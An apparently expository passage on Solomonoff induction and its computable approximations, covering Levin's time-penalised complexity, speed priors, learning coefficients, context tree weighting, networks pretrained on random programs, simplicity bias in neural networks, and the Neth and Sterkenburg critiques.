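### Charging for time

Levin suggested a charge for running time, which avoids a sharp cutoff:

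$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to output $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

Unlike $K$, $Kt$ is computable. Any program that prints $x$ gives an upper bound $B$ on $Kt(x)$. A program of $\ell$ bits can improve on this bound only if it finishes within $2^{B-\ell}$ steps, so we can stop running it after that. The search is still impractical. Finding the ring program from 80 recorded bits would take about $2^{90}$ steps, or 40 billion years at a billion steps per second.

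The ring's stream after 60 bits shows how the charge changes a ranking. In this example, updating a cell and copying a bit are each assumed to take one step. A second ring program uses five extra bits to update 64 cells at once, as ordinary processors can.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus $\log_2$ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, one cell at a time | 70 | 1,108,992 | 90.1 |
| Ring, 64 cells at a time | 75 | 17,328 | 89.1 |
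| Copying program with the record | 80 | 60 | 85.9 |

The penalty exactly reverses the order of the programs. The copying program now leads, so the observer still treats the next bit almost as a coin toss. The faster ring program overtakes it at the 64th bit, whereas without the penalty a ring program takes the lead at the 51st. The order of the two ring programs doesn't matter, because they make the same predictions.

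Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, sums over programs and gives less weight to those that take longer to run. In its simplest form, each program $p$ has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits and $t(p,x)$ is the time it takes to output the data $x$. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) studied the prediction losses and computing times of such priors in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*.

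The penalty for running time keeps rising while a program runs. After a million ticks, the slower ring program has taken about $2^{30}$ steps, so the bound on the observer's total loss is 100 bits instead of 70. From then on the bound rises by only about one bit each time the record doubles in length. But if a program needs twice as long for each new bit, the penalty rises by one bit per tick, and the bound is no better than the coin's. A speed prior therefore favours worlds that are quick to compute. There is no obvious reason why our world should be one of them, although an observer with a real computer couldn't predict a world that takes too long to compute anyway.

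The logarithmic penalty on running time also does little to reduce the weight of the reasoners in the malign-prior argument. A simulation of $10^{100}$ steps adds only 332 bits, and if the reasoners live under the same physics as the camera, the ordinary account incurs nearly the same penalty. A hard cap on steps would exclude both the reasoners' program and the ordinary account.

### Paying for fitted parameters

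The minimum description length method is practical because people apply it to a limited family of models, where they can find the model with the lowest total length. Hutter noted that a fitted parameter needs only about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, because $n$ observations determine it to within roughly $1/\sqrt n$. That leaves about $\sqrt n$ values worth distinguishing.

For 1,000 ticks, $\sqrt n$ is about 32, which is why five bits were enough for the noisy sensor's error rate. If the listed rates are $1/32$ apart and the true rate is near one in ten, rounding it to the nearest entry lengthens the encoded data by about 0.65 bits on average. A list twice as long would need one more bit to specify the rate but would shorten the encoded data by only half a bit.

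Counting parameters can overstate the number of bits needed to specify a model's parameters when different settings give the same predictions, as they often do in neural networks. A better measure is the share of the prior on settings almost as good as the best. With $d$ independent parameters, the share within $1/n$ of the lowest expected loss shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$, which gives the usual $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter. But suppose the predictions depend only on the product of two parameters, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the true product is 0. If the loss is the square of the product, 0.8% of the prior is within a millionth of the lowest loss, so specifying such a setting takes about 7 bits, compared with about 20 if the loss were the sum of the two parameters' squares.

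The exponent of this shrinkage is the *learning coefficient* $\lambda$, which equals $d/2$ in ordinary models and can be smaller in others. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect it to program length. For $n$ independent observations from a source that meets certain technical conditions, they prove that

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le \text{data cost at the best setting} + \lambda \log_2 n + \text{remainder}.$$

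The remainder includes the length of the model's description, and with high probability it doesn't grow with $n$.

The proof builds a single machine that works for every $n$. The machine uses coin tosses to choose smaller and smaller cubes of parameter space, with probabilities proportional to their prior weights. It generates each observation using the probabilities at the centre of the current cube. At observation $t$, the cube is small enough that the natural logarithm of the probability is off by at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, so the probability that the machine produces any given record is within a factor of 5.2 of the exact average over all parameter settings. The bound for $M$ then follows from dominance.

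The inequality goes in only one direction. A low learning coefficient guarantees a short description, but the description can still be short when the coefficient is high. For example, every model in a family may treat the ring's stream as coin tosses, even though a 70-bit program produces it.

### Averaging over context trees

*Context tree weighting* averages over a family of models, so the observer doesn't have to pick one. Each model is a tree in which the last few bits, whose number can vary, lead to a leaf with its own probability for the next bit. The average covers all trees up to a fixed depth and all the probabilities at their leaves. Because the trees share branches, the method updates only one path for each new bit.

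A tree with $k$ leaves has $2k-1$ nodes, which take at most one bit each to encode, and each leaf adds about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for its probability. A stream that alternates between 0 and 1 needs two leaves, so a million digits take at most about 24 bits, which is nearly as good as a program written for that stream.

The guarantee covers only sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The next colour of the sensor's cell depends on neighbours that the sensor doesn't see, so the last 24 bits, say, probably reveal very little about it. The method would then keep predicting the data as if they were coin tosses, whereas the capped sum, with high enough caps, would find the ring.

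### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can learn to approximate a mixture, and it then predicts without running any programs. If its training sequences come from randomly chosen programs, the mixture over these programs gives the predictions with the lowest average log loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues used this to train networks to approximate the capped $M$.

"Learning Universal Predictors" introduces BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions in which every program is valid. Each program could use 200 memory cells and output up to 256 symbols. The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes on the programs' output, using 500,000 batches of 128 sequences each. For comparison, they also trained networks on sources that context trees can describe and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

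The result is clearest for the context-tree sources, where the largest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched context tree weighting, the best possible predictor. On the random programs, nobody can compute the best possible score, so the researchers used an upper bound, the length of the generating program after removing useless instructions. All the networks beat it, but the bound is loose, so this doesn't show that they came close to the ideal.

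Training on random programs slightly improved the transformers' accuracy on the algorithmic tasks. However, the transformers did badly when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, which is a serious weakness for an observer whose record keeps growing.

Others have since used random programs to pretrain models for different tasks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) argues that running random bits through a computer enriches them enough to be useful before anyone has chosen a task. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses a generator to write the programs in a language like BrainPhoque.

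*PRECOCIAL* (2026) compares results on puzzles. Its universal-prior network learned from the outputs of random programs before training on each puzzle. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Preliminary training | 8-puzzle solved | Sokoban solved | Blocksworld solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Random programs | 15.4% | 4.9% | 0% |
| *PRECOCIAL*'s own search for a curriculum | 23.7% | 7.3% | 13.7% |

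Random programs helped on two of the three puzzles, though the networks still failed most of the time. The 13.7% average on Blocksworld is less impressive than it looks, because the published spread implies that one run solved about 41% of the puzzles and the other two solved none.

### A small average error can hide a large one

A trained network only approximates the mixture. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculate how much this can increase prediction error. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which the network's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's. If we draw environments from the training prior, the network's total squared prediction error exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta \ln 2$ on average. In a particular environment $\mu$, however, the excess can be on the order of $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$.

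For example, $M$ gives the first 80 bits of the ring's stream a probability of about $2^{-70}$. Suppose a network agrees with $M$ everywhere, except that after those 80 bits it treats each bit as a fair coin toss for the next $10^{15}$ ticks. This adds at most one bit of loss per tick, and only on the tiny fraction of streams that begin this way. Averaged over all streams, the network's total loss is therefore less than a millionth of a bit above the ideal, yet someone watching the ring would have to wait $10^{15}$ ticks for a useful prediction.

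Changing the machine can also weaken the average guarantee. If the test environments come from another machine's prior, the bound multiplies $\eta$ by up to $4^c$, where $c$ is the largest difference between program lengths on the two machines. With $c = 500$, $4^c$ is about $10^{301}$. Li and Teng drafted their proofs with AI tools and say they checked and revised all of them.

Their analysis suggests including sequences from rings in the training data as a remedy. If one training sequence in a hundred came from a ring, the worst-case term for rings as a group would be on the order of $100\,\eta$. But to do this, the trainer must already suspect that rings are important.

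### Simplicity bias in ordinary networks

Networks may be biased towards simple patterns even without such training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* by giving random parameters to a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. A function on seven binary inputs is a table of 128 answers, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. The most frequent functions all had low complexity as measured by the Lempel–Ziv method, which compresses text by finding repeated phrases.

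Mingard and colleagues developed this into a Bayesian account in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They treat the frequencies as a prior over functions and find that a function's prior probability roughly follows $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is its Lempel–Ziv complexity. The result hardly depends on how they sample the parameters, although the bias breaks down for some rarely used settings. If real data also tend to be simple in this sense, the bias could help explain why networks generalise well.

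The paper describes a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg accepts that the bias may be significant but objects to treating it as a proxy for a universal preference for simplicity. The objection is sound, because such a compressor misses the short program behind the digits of π, and a network with the same bias might also miss the ring.

### Ranking a language model's hypotheses

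Another approach uses a language model to generate hypotheses. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to generate rules that might explain small coloured grids. They multiplied each rule's accuracy by a simplicity score that falls linearly from the shortest rule to the longest. They then combined the rules' predictions and compared the result with ordinary Bayesian averaging under a uniform prior.

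| Puzzle | Rules proposed | Simplicity-weighted accuracy | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| B | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 20 | 60% | 64% |

Each grid has 25 cells, so the differences are four cells in puzzle A and one in puzzle C. Barber and colleagues also report that their method makes more cautious predictions, which they attribute to its preference for simplicity, but the scoring formula is a more likely cause. Their score is linear, so it hardly separates rules of similar length, unlike the weight $2^{-\ell}$. It also falls only linearly with the number of wrong cells, while the Bayesian weights fall exponentially. The experiment therefore compares a gradual scoring rule with a steep one and doesn't test the universal prior.

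### Neth's dilemma

Neth argued in 2023 that the standard replies to the two main difficulties with Solomonoff's method undermine each other. One reply is that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the end, because the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely converge. The other is that incomputability doesn't matter, because people can use computable approximations. Neth's objection is that these approximations need not converge.

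The convergence theorem relies on universal priors dominating one another, but computable predictors can't all do this. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor assigns probability zero to some computable stream. A second predictor may assign that stream a positive probability. If so, it must also assign a positive probability to the two predictors moving towards complete disagreement as shared data accumulates.

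Suppose two observers mix all hypotheses whose text takes at most 64 bits, with the same generous cap on running time. One uses $U$, where the ring takes 70 bits, and the other uses $W$, where it takes 29. Both include the coin. On the ring's stream, the second observer soon predicts every bit with near certainty. The first never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, if no other hypothesis within the limits does better than the coin. More data will not make their predictions agree, because the first observer has given the correct hypothesis no weight.

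We could accept only approximations that converge with one another. But these would all have to rule out some of the same computable streams in advance, and the method's main attraction was that it ruled out none. Alternatively, an observer could claim to hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only to calculate with it. Neth doubts this is possible, since any physical observer presumably represents and acts on something computable.

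Approximations can still be useful despite this dilemma, because an observer can raise the cap to 128 bits and find the ring on either machine. But the convergence theorem for $M$ doesn't guarantee anything about predictions made before then, and the observer can't tell from the record alone how high the cap has to be.

### Whether the ideal can guide design

Solomonoff later described algorithmic probability as a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, nobody can reach the ideal, but better methods come closer to it. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal for some machine.

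The construction resembles $U_{\text{bad}}$. For any computable predictor, we can define a universal machine that runs it when the program begins with 0 and runs anything else only when the program begins with a 1 followed by 10,000 particular digits. If programs are capped at 5,000 bits, the chosen predictor is the only hypothesis left. Even a predictor that always assigns probability one half is then a perfect approximation. Saying that machine learning is getting closer to Solomonoff's ideal is therefore uninformative unless one also specifies the machine and the caps.

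Sterkenburg finds that the ideal gives designers almost no guidance. It doesn't specify which machine to approximate or which approximation works better in the short run, and every computable version loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. The only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which proposes an ideal for learning the prior itself, concedes that its method is just as incomputable and that its suggestions may be just as impractical.

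A defender can answer part of this by fixing an ordinary machine in advance. Predictors can then be tested against the ideal without computing $M$, because $M$ never loses more than $\ell$ bits in total on the output of an $\ell$-bit program. If a predictor loses 1,000 bits on the ring's stream, it has missed at least 930 bits' worth of pattern. Designers can run a predictor on the output of many short programs, see where its loss exceeds the program's length, and adjust its training. The experiments with random programs are a start on this.

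Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor will fail such a test on some data stream, but the program that generates that stream may be long or slow, because it has to contain the predictor or a way of rebuilding it. For a large network, that means storing billions of parameters or repeating the whole training run. A predictor could therefore fail on that stream and still do well on the output of every short, fast program.

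This gives the ideal a practical use but doesn't fully answer Sterkenburg, because the designer still has to choose the language in which the test programs are short. A test that covers all programs of up to 30 bits would include the ring on $W$ but not on $U$.
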